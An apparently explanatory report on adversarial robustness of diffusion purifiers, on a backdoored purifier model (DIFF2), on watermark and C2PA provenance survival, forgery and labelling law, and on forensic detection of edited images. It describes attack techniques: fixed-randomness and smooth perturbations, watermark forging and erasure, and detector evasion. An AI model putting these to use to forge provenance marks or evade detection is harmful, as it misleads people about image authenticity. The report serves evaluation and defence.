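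Despite its name, purification can also move attacked images further from the clean originals. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) measured a distance of 1.08 before purification and 3.64 afterwards. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) similarly finds that purification rarely reverses a perturbation and mostly smooths or redirects it.

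Cleaning protects against attacks by reducing the effect of an attacker's small changes to the input, even though it doesn't restore the original picture. When Liu and Wei kept the random noise the same and varied the input slightly, the cleaned images differed from each other only about a quarter as much as the inputs had.

A printed patch should be much harder to remove this way because it is large and strong. If it shows a natural-looking dog, a diffusion model is likely to keep it.

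### How randomness made purification look stronger

In the original tests, a classifier protected by DiffPure still correctly labelled about 71% of attacked pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Later researchers improved the attack and obtained much lower figures for the same defence.

To attack a purified system, a tester calculates how each change to the input would affect the final answer. This requires working backwards through every denoising step, which takes more memory than most computers have. Nie and colleagues used a numerical method that avoids storing the steps, but *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) found that it guided the attack poorly. Lee and Kim instead worked backwards through a process with fewer steps, and accuracy in their tests fell from 74.4% to 46.8%. A cruder shortcut, which treats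 the purifier as if it returned the image unchanged, had given 81.5%. *ADBM* (2024) reported an accuracy of 45.8% under another improved attack.

Randomness caused the rest of the overestimate. DiffPure draws new noise every time, so an attacker prepares a perturbation for one set of random numbers and the defence then uses another. Liu and Wei compared the best perturbations for two sets and found a correlation of only 0.08. The standard remedy, averaging the calculation over many sets, raised the correlation with the best attack to 0.17. When they used the same random numbers for the attack and the test, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7%.

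A real attacker usually can't choose the defender's random numbers, so 23.7% exaggerates the danger of a single attempt. But the result shows that much of the apparent protection came from the difficulty of finding a harmful perturbation, which better search methods can reduce. An attacker may also submit the same picture repeatedly. If each run has a 10% chance of giving a wrong answer, ten independent runs have a 65% chance of giving at least one.

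*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) cleaned each attacked picture ten times and counted the defence as successful only if the classifier was right all ten times. It also corrected errors in earlier attack software. Accuracy under these conditions was 17.2%. The paper proposed taking a majority vote over the ten answers instead, which raised accuracy to 39.5%. If each answer independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, six or more of the ten would be wrong in only about one vote in 7,000.

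Kassis and colleagues defeated the vote with an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels. Random noise hides these changes less well than changes made to each pixel separately. They limited the changes by how visible they were, not by a fixed amount per pixel. Accuracy fell to 3.1%, even with a vote over 128 cleaned copies.

| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Attacked pictures classified correctly |
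|---|---|
| Original test by Nie and colleagues | 70.6% |
| Better calculation of the attack, Lee and Kim | 46.8% |
| Another improved attack, *ADBM* | 45.8% |
| Same random numbers in attack and test, Liu and Wei | 23.7% |
| All of ten answers must be right, Kassis and colleagues | 17.2% |
| Majority vote over ten answers, Kassis and colleagues | 39.5% |
| Smooth changes, majority vote over 128 answers, Kassis and colleagues | 3.1% |

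The tests used different classifiers and samples of pictures, so small differences between the rows mean little. In every test, the attacker had full knowledge of the purifier and the classifier. An outsider at the airfield would know less and probably succeed less often. None of the tests involved object detectors, so the exact figures may not apply to detectors.

MimicDiffusion, a purifier developed after DiffPure, is a similar case. It builds its output entirely from noise and uses the attacked picture only as a guide. Its developers reported 92.7% accuracy under attack, but Kassis and colleagues found that the original test had calculated the guide's influence incorrectly. With the correct calculation, accuracy was 25.8% by majority vote, and only 2.7% of pictures were classified correctly every time.

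### A backdoor in the purifier

The diffusion model inside a purifier is often downloaded and can itself be malicious. *Watch the Watchers! On the Security Risks of Robustness-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025, USENIX Security conference) studies an attacker who publishes a tampered diffusion model and waits for others to use it. The attacker doesn't need to know which classifier the model will protect.

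Their attack, DIFF2, relies on a faint pattern spread over the whole picture. The pattern is an adversarial perturbation that misleads many classifiers, and an honest purifier would remove most of its effect. The tampered purifier has learned to preserve this one pattern while cleaning everything else normally. On CIFAR-10, it performed as follows:

| | Honest purifier | Tampered purifier |
|---|---|---|
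| Ordinary pictures classified correctly | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Pictures with a standard attack classified correctly | 86.3% | 84.5% |
| Pictures with the attacker's pattern classified wrongly | 11.6% | 81.7% |

The tampered purifier would pass the tests a careful buyer might run on ordinary and attacked pictures, because neither set includes the secret pattern.

The attack also worked on larger photographs, where 74% of pictures with the pattern misled a common type of classifier. It was less effective against a vision transformer, a different kind of network, which was misled by 35% of the small pictures with the pattern and 46% of the larger ones. The pattern had to cover most of the picture. When it covered only a quarter, it misled the classifier about 10% of the time, hardly more often than with a purifier without the backdoor. A small sticker on a plane would therefore probably not activate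 this backdoor. The attacker would need to alter the whole digital image between the camera and the purifier.

Some defenders use diffusion models to prove that small changes to a picture can't alter a classifier's answer. They add noise to many copies of the picture, denoise them and check how often the classifier gives the same answer. If the answers agree often enough, no perturbation below a certain size can change the result. In one test on pictures with the attacker's pattern, 59.8% of answers were correct and guaranteed with an untampered diffusion model, but only 8.7% with a tampered one. On ordinary pictures, tampering lowered the figure only from 61.4% to 59.8%.

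Li and colleagues then tried several defences. One limited how far the cleaned picture could differ from the input. At the tighter of two limits, the attacker's pattern still succeeded 85.6% of the time, and accuracy on pictures with ordinary attacks fell to 33.4%. Adversarial training of the classifier worked better, reducing the pattern's success rate to 22.2%, but the rate rose to 49.5% when the attacker prepared a stronger pattern with this training in mind.

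They also considered Elijah, a tool that looks for backdoors in image generators. It relies on the trigger being in the starting noise and always leading to the same output. They expect it to fail on a purifier, because there the trigger is in the input image and the outputs all differ.

### Checking the whole chain

An operator can reduce these risks by finding out who trained each model in the chain and who has modified it since. A digital signature or checksum can show that a downloaded file is the one its publisher released, but not that the publisher is honest. In the DIFF2 study, the publisher is the attacker. Li and colleagues cite reports of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models.

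The operator should then test the complete chain on photographs of the site in which people have marked the objects. For an upscaler, the most useful test is to run the detector on the original small pictures, on enlargements made by a fixed formula, and on the upscaler's output. If the detector finds the planes in the first two sets but reports trucks in the third, the upscaler is the likely cause, even if its pictures look good. The operator should check the results for each class separately, as with detectors trained on generated images, because an attack on one class barely changes the average in a system with many classes.

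An operator could keep making this comparison while the system is running and send a picture to a person whenever the detector gives different results for the small and enlarged versions. This would cause many false alarms, because even upscalers that nobody has tampered with change what a detector finds, as in the example of the ship that turned into a bird. Keeping the original pictures would still let an investigator check later which program introduced a mistake.

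This comparison is less useful for a backdoored purifier, because the tampered model behaves almost exactly like a clean one until the attacker uses the pattern. Two purifiers from unrelated sources would probably give different results for a picture with the pattern, since the clean one would usually remove the pattern's effect. Running both doubles the computation for a step that is already slow, and it helps only if the same attacker hasn't tampered with both. Retraining a downloaded model on trusted pictures might weaken hidden behaviour, but Duba-Sullivan and colleagues have not yet tested whether AdvSR survives it.

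Finally, testers need to attack the system with full knowledge of its defences. To test a purifier, they need to work backwards through the real cleaning process, repeat each test with different random numbers, and include smooth changes to the image as well as pixel-by-pixel noise. To test a defence against printed patches, they need to design a new pattern against the defended detector, print it and photograph it from the real camera's distance.

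## Watermarks and provenance records on edited images

Suppose a newspaper publishes a photograph of a peaceful demonstration, and someone uses an AI editor to add a burning car. People who see the edited picture on a social network can't tell that AI added the car. The company that runs the editor can record the edit in signed data stored in the file or in a watermark hidden in the image.

### Signed provenance records

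The main standard for provenance records is C2PA, maintained by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies. When a camera or editing program saves an image, it writes a list of statements, such as "edited with generative AI", and computes a hash of the image data, a short number that changes completely if even one pixel changes. It then signs a summary containing the hashes of the image and of each statement, and adds a certificate naming the signer. If anyone later changes a pixel or a statement, verification fails.

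Editing software that supports the standard keeps the earlier provenance record and adds its own. The altered demonstration picture could then carry one record from the camera and another from the editing software, and a reader could see that the car was added during editing.

A valid signature on a provenance record shows who made the statements in it and that nobody has changed them since, but the statements can still be false. In 2025 Nikon revoked the signing certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer used the camera's multiple-exposure mode to get a signature on a picture it had not taken.

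Provenance records are also easy to lose because they are stored alongside the image data in the file. According to the legal news site Mondaq, metadata can disappear when people copy, reformat or re-upload a picture. Screenshots don't preserve it either.

### Watermarks in the pixels and in the starting noise

A watermark survives a screenshot because it is part of the picture. In one design, a neural network adds a faint pattern that encodes a message, and a second network, the decoder, reads the message. TrustMark and VINE each hide 100 bits in an existing photograph this way.

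The other design puts the message in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. Gaussian Shading, for example, scrambles the message's bits so that the noise still looks random, then uses them to set the sign of each noise value, positive for 1 and negative for 0. A latent of 16,384 values can hold 256 bits, each repeated 64 times. To read them, software runs the denoising backwards, as in the inversion used for editing, and takes a majority vote over the 64 signs for each bit. Even if inversion recovers each sign 60% of the time, the vote gives the right bit more than 90% of the time.

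Watermarks embedded in the starting noise mainly suit images that a model generates, because a photograph from a camera has no starting noise. ZoDiac can watermark an existing photograph by finding a latent that reproduces it and marking that latent.

### How many bits must match

A decoder returns a message for every picture, including unmarked ones. If the message has 48 bits and the picture is unmarked, each bit has a 50% chance of matching the expected message, so about 24 match by luck. The chance that at least k match is:

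P(k) = [C(48, k) + C(48, k + 1) + … + C(48, 48)] / 2⁴⁸

Here C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of 48. The operator picks a threshold for k, and this sets the false-positive rate, the share of unmarked pictures that the software wrongly reports as marked. The last column assumes that an edit has left each bit of a real watermark with an 80% chance of being right:

| Matching bits required | Unmarked pictures that pass | Edited marked pictures that pass |
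|---|---|---|
| 24 | 56% | almost 100% |
| 32 | 1.5% | 99% |
| 33 | 0.66% | 98% |
| 41 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Researchers often allow up to 1% false positives, which requires at least 33 matches. At that threshold, a social network that checked 100 million unmarked pictures a day would wrongly flag about 660,000 of them. Requiring 41 matches would reduce this to about 31, but the network would miss most of the edited watermarked pictures. Published survival rates at a 1% threshold therefore overstate what a large network could achieve.

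The calculation also assumes that decoders produce fair, independent bits from unmarked pictures, which real decoders may not do. Testers can instead set the threshold from the scores of real unmarked pictures, but they need many pictures. In Lee and Cho (2026), *Latent Watermarks Under Generative Editing*, thresholds set from 100 pictures to give 1% false positives gave between 0.8% and 3.4% on 500 others.

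### Why ordinary editing removes watermarks

Someone who adds a burning car to a photograph may remove its watermark without knowing it had one. Most diffusion editors regenerate the whole picture, and they are trained to produce a good-looking result that follows the instruction, not to preserve a pattern that people can't see. Even the small errors from encoding and decoding the picture may change its pixels more than the watermark did.

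*Are Watermarked Images Editable?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much editing with FLUX.1 Kontext damages three watermarks, VINE, TrustMark and SleeperMark. All three were detectable before editing. Afterwards, software detected between 16% and 75% of the watermarks, depending on the watermark and the pictures. SleeperMark hides 48 bits in a picture as a model generates it. In its pictures of churches, an average of 65.8% of the bits, or about 32, were still correct after editing. Detection requires at least 33 correct bits, and only 34% of the pictures passed.

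A better decoder might find what the original one misses. Wu and colleagues retrained the VINE and TrustMark decoders on edited pictures, using up to 3,200 edits, but detection on new pictures of bedrooms stayed between 15% and 23%. The decoders had memorised the training examples. This suggests that the edit had destroyed most of the message, in which case no decoder can recover it. For a random message of B bits, the chance of getting at least one bit wrong is

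P_error ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / B

where I is the amount of information about the message, in bits, that remains in the edited picture. If 10 bits of information remain from a 48-bit message, any decoder gets the full message wrong at least 77% of the time. Detection is easier than reading the whole message, because 33 matching bits are enough.

### Eight watermarks and five editors

Lee and Cho tested eight watermarks placed in the starting noise or in a latent fitted to the image. They generated images from 100 captions and made five types of edit to each, including swapping an object, replacing the background and changing the style. They used five editors, including Prompt-to-Prompt with and without null-text inversion, and ran each at four strengths. They measured detection right after the edit and again after applying one of seven distortions: a brightness change, a contrast change, JPEG compression,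 blur, a denoising filter, and two kinds of encoding and decoding by a neural network.

The table shows the lowest and highest detection rates across the five editors at their main settings:

| Watermark | After the edit alone | After the edit and a distortion (average of seven) |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 63–80% | 36–47% |
| PRC | 99–100% | 80–93% |
| ZoDiac | 99–100% | 82–91% |
| HSTR | 100% | 93–97% |
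| HSQR | 100% | 99–100% |
| TAG-WM, T2SMark, Gaussian Shading | 100% | 100% |

Tree-Ring, an early design that draws rings in the frequency pattern of the noise, was the only watermark that editing alone often removed. PRC and ZoDiac survived almost every edit but lost up to a fifth of their detections when the edited image was then distorted. This matters because people usually post a picture after editing it, and the social network compresses it again.

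A detection rate of 100% can hide a weakening watermark. Lee and Cho therefore also measured the separation between the scores of marked and unmarked pictures:

d′ = (μ_marked − μ_unmarked) / √(½ · (σ²_marked + σ²_unmarked))

Here μ is the average score and σ is the spread. Suppose d′ is 8 before editing and each edit reduces it to 60% of its previous value. With bell-shaped score distributions of equal spread and a threshold set for 1% false positives, the detection rate is about 99% after the first edit (d′ = 4.8) and about 71% after the second (d′ = 2.9).

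In the experiment, the first edit left 56% to 70% of the original separation in the six methods for which it could be measured. Over five successive edits, detection of Tree-Ring fell from 98% to 6%. Detection of five other watermarks stayed at 100%, although the separation was shrinking in four of them. Strengthening the mark increased the separation after editing in both methods where it was tried, but also changed the picture more.

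These results look much better than those for FLUX.1 Kontext, but the two studies used different watermarks, pictures and editors. The benchmark included no editors trained on instructions, such as FLUX.1 Kontext, and no watermarks designed to survive editing.

### Training the watermark, or training the editor

Robust-Wide and VINE are watermarks designed to survive editing. Robust-Wide runs an instruction-based editor during training, so the network that adds the watermark learns patterns that the decoder can still read after an edit. VINE is based on the finding that diffusion editing suppresses fine detail. It is trained with simpler kinds of damage that have a similar effect, and it uses a generative model to make the watermark harder to see.

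The weakness of this approach is that a watermark that survives one editor may not survive another. In tests by Wu and colleagues, VINE survived at least 99.8% of edits by an older editor called DiffusionCLIP, but only 24% to 65% of those by FLUX.1 Kontext. A photograph watermarked today may also be edited with tools that don't exist yet.

In May 2026 Wu and colleagues proposed SafeMark, which trains the editor to keep whatever watermark a picture already has. The training loss is:

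λ_edit · |x_ref − x_edit| + λ_wm · (1 − A)

Here x_ref is the edit that the original editor would have made, x_edit is the new editor's result, and the two λ values weight the two goals. A is a soft measure of how many bits the watermark's decoder gets right. If the true bit is 1, a decoder output of 0.9 contributes 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 to the average, while an output of 0.1 contributes 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

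For FLUX.1 Kontext, they trained a small set of added weights that are active only in the last 6 of 28 denoising steps, after the layout has formed. When the added weights were active in all 28 steps, the editor sometimes ignored the instruction. The finished editor needs neither the decoder nor the message. Detection rates were:

| Watermark | Pictures | FLUX.1 Kontext | With SafeMark |
|---|---|---|---|
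| VINE | Bedrooms | 23.9% | 100% |
| VINE | Churches | 42.2% | 100% |
| VINE | General photographs | 65.0% | 100% |
| TrustMark | Bedrooms | 16.1% | 100% |
| TrustMark | Churches | 41.7% | 99.4% |
| TrustMark | General photographs | 60.6% | 98.9% |
| SleeperMark | Bedrooms | 17.8% | 99.4% |
| SleeperMark | Churches | 33.9% | 100% |
| SleeperMark | General scenes | 75.0% | 97.8% |

An editor could reach such rates by stamping the same message on every picture. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues edited unmarked pictures, and software found a watermark in at most 1.1% of the results. They also edited pictures carrying random messages that were new to the editor, and 92% to 99% of the message bits survived. The edits looked almost the same as before, apart from softer brush strokes and rain in some pictures. However, each test set had only 30 pictures, and each version of the editor learned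 to preserve one kind of watermark.

SafeMark can't make a watermark more robust than it already was. The VINE watermark, for example, almost disappears if someone rotates a picture by 2 degrees, even without an edit. A simpler alternative is for an operator who has the watermark's encoder to read the message, edit the picture as usual and write the message back. Wu and colleagues found that this preserved the bits better and changed the picture less, but it writes a message onto every picture, including those that arrived without one. Both methods depend on the operator's cooperation, so someone who runs an unmodified editor at home will still remove most of these marks.

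### What commercial systems do

SynthID is Google's watermark for AI-generated content, and the company also uses C2PA provenance records. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) writes that Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI are partners in using SynthID, which could let one tool check pictures from several companies. The announcement doesn't include detection rates after editing or upscaling.

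When Google added SynthID to a generative editing tool in Google Photos in February 2025, it warned that some edits, such as changing the colour of a small flower in the background, might be too slight for SynthID to mark and detect.

Google relies on signed C2PA provenance records to identify upscaled images. Its Pixel 10 Pro phones use a diffusion model to sharpen photographs taken at very long zoom, and they label the results in the record as edited with AI tools.

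### Labels for upscaled and fabricated pictures

The label "edited with AI" can truthfully apply to both a sharpened holiday photograph and a photograph of a demonstration with a burning car added. In 2024, photographers complained that Meta was labelling their pictures "Made with AI" after minor retouching, and the company changed the wording to "AI info". If most photographs from new phones carry such a label, people will learn to ignore it.

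European rules are meant to separate the two cases by the effect of the change. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt standard editing from marking. Their examples include noise reduction, sharpening, rescaling a video clip and filling in pixels for greater clarity. Edits require a mark if they add or remove objects or people in a way that changes the meaning of a picture, or if they substantially change a face.

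A diffusion upscaler's results may or may not qualify for the exemption. Most are only sharper, but the upscaler that turned a blurred ship into a bird changed what the picture showed. The company can't tell which has happened without the true scene for comparison, so it can't reliably apply the exemption to individual pictures. Marking every upscaled picture is safer, as long as the mark states what the tool did.

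A signed record can show how AI was used in an image. IPTC (2026), the standards body for news metadata, has a list of source types that separates pictures created by generative AI from those edited with it and those altered by other algorithms. The record can also name the software and link to the original. A viewer who learns only that AI was involved can't tell whether it changed the texture of a wall or added a car. The Vancouver police pictures were correctly labelled, but people still had to work out for themselves that some banknotes had changed.

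### False and forged marks

Someone may also want to make a real photograph look fake. The easiest way is to upload it to a hosted editor and ask for a trivial change, such as slightly brighter colours. The edited image can carry a genuine watermark even though the scene is real, so a politician could dismiss the picture as AI-generated.

A forger can also add a watermark without using its encoder. Wu and colleagues did this by adding an adversarial perturbation of at most 2 levels out of 255 to unmarked pictures, which made the decoder read the expected message. With two of the watermarks, SafeMark preserved the forged message through an edit every time, so a mark's survival does not prove who added it.

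The European Commission would like people to be able to detect watermarks on their own devices, but an attacker who has the decoder can use it to forge watermarks or compute perturbations that erase them. Keeping the decoder on a company's server makes these attacks harder, but people then have to send their pictures to the company.

A C2PA record is harder to forge than a watermark because the forger needs a trusted signing key, but it is much easier to remove.

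### Labelling duties in Europe, California and China

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can read and detect. It has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, so the duty now covers all systems. Organisations that use AI to make a deepfake must also label it visibly. The European Commission's definition of deepfakes includes realistic objects, places and events as well as people, and doesn't require intent to deceive. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

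People who use an editor privately have no duty to label the result. If a private user added a burning car to a photo, only the company behind the editor would have to mark the picture.

California and China have similar laws:

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2026, or December 2026 for older systems | August 2026 for generators with more than a million monthly users | September 2025 |
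| Mark that software can read | Required | Required | Required in the file's metadata |
| Visible label | Required on deepfakes from organisations | Generators must offer users the option | Required where content could mislead the public |
| Social networks | No duty under Article 50 | Large ones must show provenance data from January 2027 | Must check for marks and label what they find |

China also prohibits maliciously removing or forging the labels. Separate EU rules may lead very large platforms to label deepfakes.

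A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply with the EU's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page (2026), independent experts wrote the code and published it on 10 June 2026, and by 18 November, 103 organisations, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Black Forest Labs, had signed the part for providers. Companies that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate.

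Signatories to the code add both a signed provenance record and an invisible watermark to images. IPTC concludes that C2PA is the only existing technology that meets the code's description of the record. Signatories must also provide free detection and, by 2 February 2027, a way for people to find the right detector without trying every company's tool.

The code also covers editing. When a user uploads a picture, the company must keep any existing marks in the metadata, as far as technically feasible. The passage IPTC quotes mentions only metadata, so the company could comply with it and still erase a photographer's invisible watermark, the loss SafeMark was designed to prevent.

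### Can mandatory marks work?

The main criticism is that marks identify edits by honest users but miss those by people who want to deceive, since they can choose an editor that adds no mark. The AI Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover Article 50, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can delete the step that adds the watermark. The human rights group WITNESS (2026) asked for stronger requirements on such models in its comments on the second draft of the code.

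Defenders of the code reply that one marking can survive when another is lost. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that the code generally calls for several kinds of marking because no single technique is enough. For example, a screenshot removes the signed record but leaves the watermark. Layering works well against accidental loss, and many misleading pictures come from ordinary users of hosted services, like the false pictures of suspects that people made with Grok. It offers little protection against a determined forger, because running an image once through an editor that adds no markings can remove both layers.

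*Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) points out that a mark only software can read tells nothing to a friend who receives the picture in a group chat. The visible label on deepfakes solves this only for images shared by organisations. Social networks could read the hidden marks and show a notice, but Article 50 doesn't oblige them to. Massin, by contrast, worries that overlapping labels and legal notices will make it harder for people to find the information they need.

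A mark that passes a strict test is good evidence that a particular company's tool processed a picture, though the mark could be forged. A missing mark is much weaker evidence that a picture is real. The demonstration photograph with the burning car, for example, might have lost its mark in a screenshot or a second edit, or come from a tool that never added one.

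## Recognising generated or edited images without a watermark

If the demonstration photograph with the burning car carries no watermark or provenance record, an investigator can examine only the pixels. A forensic classifier takes an image and returns a score, which is higher for images that look generated or edited. Researchers often report a classifier's AUC, the chance that a random fake gets a higher score than a random real photograph. As a percentage, an AUC of 100 is perfect and 50 is no better than guessing.

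### Traces that generators leave

Most forensic classifiers learn from labelled examples of real photographs and generated images. They pick up regularities that people don't notice, such as traces of upsampling, the step in which a generator enlarges its internal grid of numbers. The simplest form copies each number into a two-by-two block. Adjacent numbers in the same block are then more alike than adjacent numbers in different blocks, and some of this pattern can remain in the finished image.

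These traces vary between generators. In *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025), most of the classifiers compared were trained on images from ProGAN, an older generator, and did much worse on diffusion images. The paper also warns that a camera's own processing can resemble upsampling. Newer classifiers do better on standard benchmarks. *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) reports 97.4% accuracy on one benchmark and 85.8% on a more varied one.

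Benchmarks can contain accidental clues to which images are generated. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) examined Chameleon, a collection of images from the web. All 14,863 real images were 500 pixels wide, but only one of the 11,170 generated images was. A program that checked only the width would score almost perfectly on Chameleon and be useless anywhere else.

### Reconstruction tests

Another approach passes an image through a diffusion model, or only its encoder and decoder, and measures how closely it comes back. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, describe three such tests:

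- DIRE: |x − R(I(x))|
- LaRE²: (ε − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t · E(x) + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, t))², averaged over several draws of the noise ε
- AEROBLADE: LPIPS(x, D(E(x)))

DIRE uses inversion to find the starting noise for an image, regenerates the image from that noise, and compares its pixels with the original's. LaRE² saves time by adding noise to the image's latent once and measuring how well the network predicts that noise. AEROBLADE skips the diffusion steps and only encodes and decodes the image. DIRE and LaRE² pass their measurements to a trained classifier, while AEROBLADE compares its result with a threshold.

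A model tends to reconstruct its own generated images more closely than photographs because they are already among the images it can produce. If a decoder could output only even brightness values, it could reconstruct a generated pixel of 120 exactly, but a camera pixel of 121 would have to become 120 or 122. Real decoders have subtler limits. For example, they reproduce the fine random noise of a camera sensor poorly.

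Measuring how much an autoencoder (a paired encoder and decoder) changes an image works best with the generator's exact decoder. Pandey tested eight autoencoders, with thresholds that allowed 5% false positives. The exact decoders of four Stable Diffusion versions detected 94% to 100% of the images those versions generated, but nearly identical decoders detected only 7% to 42%. An investigator who doesn't know which program made an image would have to try many decoders, and some companies don't publish theirs.

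Ordinary processing also weakens the signal. Pandey trained classifiers on real photographs and copies of them passed through an autoencoder. One resize followed by JPEG compression, or a mild blur, reduced the share of fakes the classifiers caught by 19 to 27 percentage points. AEROBLADE instead flagged 48% of slightly blurred real photographs as fake, because a picture with little fine detail is easy to reconstruct.

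### Local edits and regenerated files

The new content in an edited photograph may cover only a small area, such as a burning car added to a street. Unless the program pastes that area back into the original file, the street behind the car has also passed through the decoder.

Methods that map the edited region look for places where the compression pattern or sensor noise doesn't match the rest of the picture, or for an unnatural boundary. Researchers score the resulting map by comparing it with the true region:

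F1 = 2 · correct pixels / (2 · correct pixels + wrongly marked pixels + missed pixels)

If the burning car covers 10,000 pixels, a map that marks 8,000 of them plus 4,000 pixels of street scores 16,000 / 22,000, or 0.73.

Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *TGIF2*, tested such methods on inpainted photographs, including edits by the FLUX.1 family:

| Method | F1, edited area pasted into the original | F1, whole picture regenerated |
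|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| TruFor | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| MMFusion | 0.64 | 0.13 |

Regeneration leaves similar traces across the whole picture, so these methods have little contrast to detect. Retraining on regenerated pictures raised MMFusion's score to 0.74, but versions retrained on pictures from one generator did much worse on pictures from others. Some retrained models had also learned to mark prominent objects. In one example, the editor had changed a sign in the background, but the model marked a tennis racket.

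Classifiers that judge the picture as a whole can mistake re-encoding for generated content. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) passed real photographs through an autoencoder without editing them, and one leading classifier labelled 91% of them fake. Two commercial services were right more than 90% of the time on fully re-encoded edits, but only about 55% of the time when the area around the generated content had not gone through the autoencoder. These classifiers had mostly learned to recognise re-encoding, so they can flag a harmless change of brightness and miss a generated burning car.

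### Results on current editors

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Edit*, published in November, tested classifiers on 1,950 edits by Google's Nano Banana and 1,950 real photographs. None of the published classifiers they tried exceeded an AUC of 58 without retraining. They then retrained three forensic methods, TruFor, MVSS-Net and PIM, on Nano Banana's edits, and trained a vision-language model of their own to give a verdict and draw boxes around the changes. These are the AUCs on smaller sets of edits by three editors:

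| Classifier | Nano Banana | Qwen-Image-Edit | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor, retrained | 94.1 | 41.2 | 47.4 |
| MVSS-Net, retrained | 100.0 | 69.0 | 55.5 |
| PIM, retrained | 93.2 | 70.3 | 54.6 |
| Nguyen and colleagues' model | 78.8 | 66.9 | 48.0 |
| Best published classifier, not retrained | 57.6 | 61.1 | 66.4 |

The Nano Banana and Qwen edits used the same photographs and instructions, so the drop comes from the change of editor. To find out what the classifiers had learned, Nguyen and colleagues compared each source photograph with altered versions of it, all resized and compressed in the same way. Retrained TruFor had an AUC of 82.4 on edited pictures whose edited area had been replaced with the original, and 71.9 on original photographs with only the edited area pasted in, so it detected the editor's general trace more easily than the edit itself. Nano Banana also adds an invisible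 watermark to its output, and the team could not establish whether the classifiers had partly learned to detect it.

Locating the edits was even harder. The best retrained method reached an average overlap (IoU) of 35% with the true region, and the best published method without retraining reached 10%. The team's own model drew its box around the entire picture for 65% of the edits it caught. *LocateEdit-Bench* (2026), a collection of 231,000 edited images, gives some reason to expect progress. In edits by Qwen-Image-Edit, the changed regions were on average darker and less colourful than their surroundings. This average difference can help train a better method, but it doesn't locate the change in a particular photograph, where a dark area may just be a dark car.

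### Photographs that were only upscaled or denoised

A latent diffusion upscaler ends with the same decoding step as a generator, so a classifier that has learned to recognise decoding may flag a real photograph that was only upscaled. *Adversarial Magnification to Deceive Deepfake Detection through Super Resolution* (2024) applied AI upscaling to real and fake faces. Deepfake classifiers then flagged more of the real faces and missed more of the fakes. Mareen and colleagues also found that generative upscaling substantially weakened the traces of inpainting.

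Milder processing had a smaller effect in *Beyond Real or Fake* (2026), which tested a classifier that sorts pictures into camera photographs, tampered, synthetic and retouched images. Denoising raised the share of camera photographs it misclassified from 37.5%, already a high rate for unprocessed photographs, to 41.5%.

Phones denoise and merge exposures automatically. *Deepfakes* (2025), a position paper on what counts as a real image, reports a small experiment that compared iPhone photos of the same scenes in good and poor light. One classifier's accuracy dropped by 50% in poor light, which the paper attributes to the phone's automatic enhancement. Some phone processing can also invent detail, even in a file that comes straight from the camera. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) shows a low-light enhancement that made a QR code unreadable, and warns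 that AI zoom can subtly change a face.

In *LAION-Mobile*, the largest test on phone pictures, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) ran twelve classifiers on 9,115 real photographs (one classifier on only 738). The results depended heavily on the threshold. The classifier UnivFD wrongly flagged 0.2% of the photographs when its threshold was set on older GAN images, and 39.1% when it was set by the same rule on a modern mixture of real and AI images. At thresholds set on the modern mixture, the twelve classifiers flagged between 17% and 91% of the photographs, and none had an AUC above 62.4 on that mixture.

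The test doesn't show that phone processing caused these false positives. Only two classifiers flagged more pictures from phones with heavier AI processing, and four flagged fewer. Almost all the phones dated from before 2021, so the results may not apply to current phones.

### Deliberate perturbations

Someone who wants a fake to evade detection can also add an adversarial perturbation. Jiang and colleagues tested this in April 2026 against the detection methods DIRE, LaRE² and AEROBLADE, using images from four generators and photographs from ImageNet. They changed each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255. When they had full knowledge of the classifier, they reduced its accuracy to nearly 0%. Perturbations computed against one detection method and applied to another reduced average accuracy to between 49% and 52%.

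Half of the test images were real, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The classifiers typically gave every attacked image the same label. In ordinary use, such a classifier would either miss all attacked fakes or flag everything.

Reconstruction tests are fragile because they rely on very small differences. One encoder described earlier changes an ordinary photograph by only about 5 levels, so a perturbation of 8 levels can easily hide the signal. Purification didn't solve the problem because it also removed these differences, lowering accuracy to between 51% and 63% even on unattacked images. After adversarial training, DIRE scored 0% to 3% under attack and LaRE² scored 23% to 90%, depending on the generator.

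Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) had been much more hopeful in *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection*. On five collections of faces, their attack reduced the accuracy of two ordinary classifiers from nearly 100% to 0%. DIRE's accuracy stayed between 39% and almost 100%, and with adversarial training it was at least 99.9% on every collection.

How each team computed its attack could explain much of this difference. The published algorithm of Sun and colleagues calculates the perturbation on the classifier alone, before the reconstruction step, so inversion and regeneration can then smooth it away. Jiang and colleagues worked backwards through the whole process. Testers of purifiers also had to do this before they found those defences' real weaknesses.

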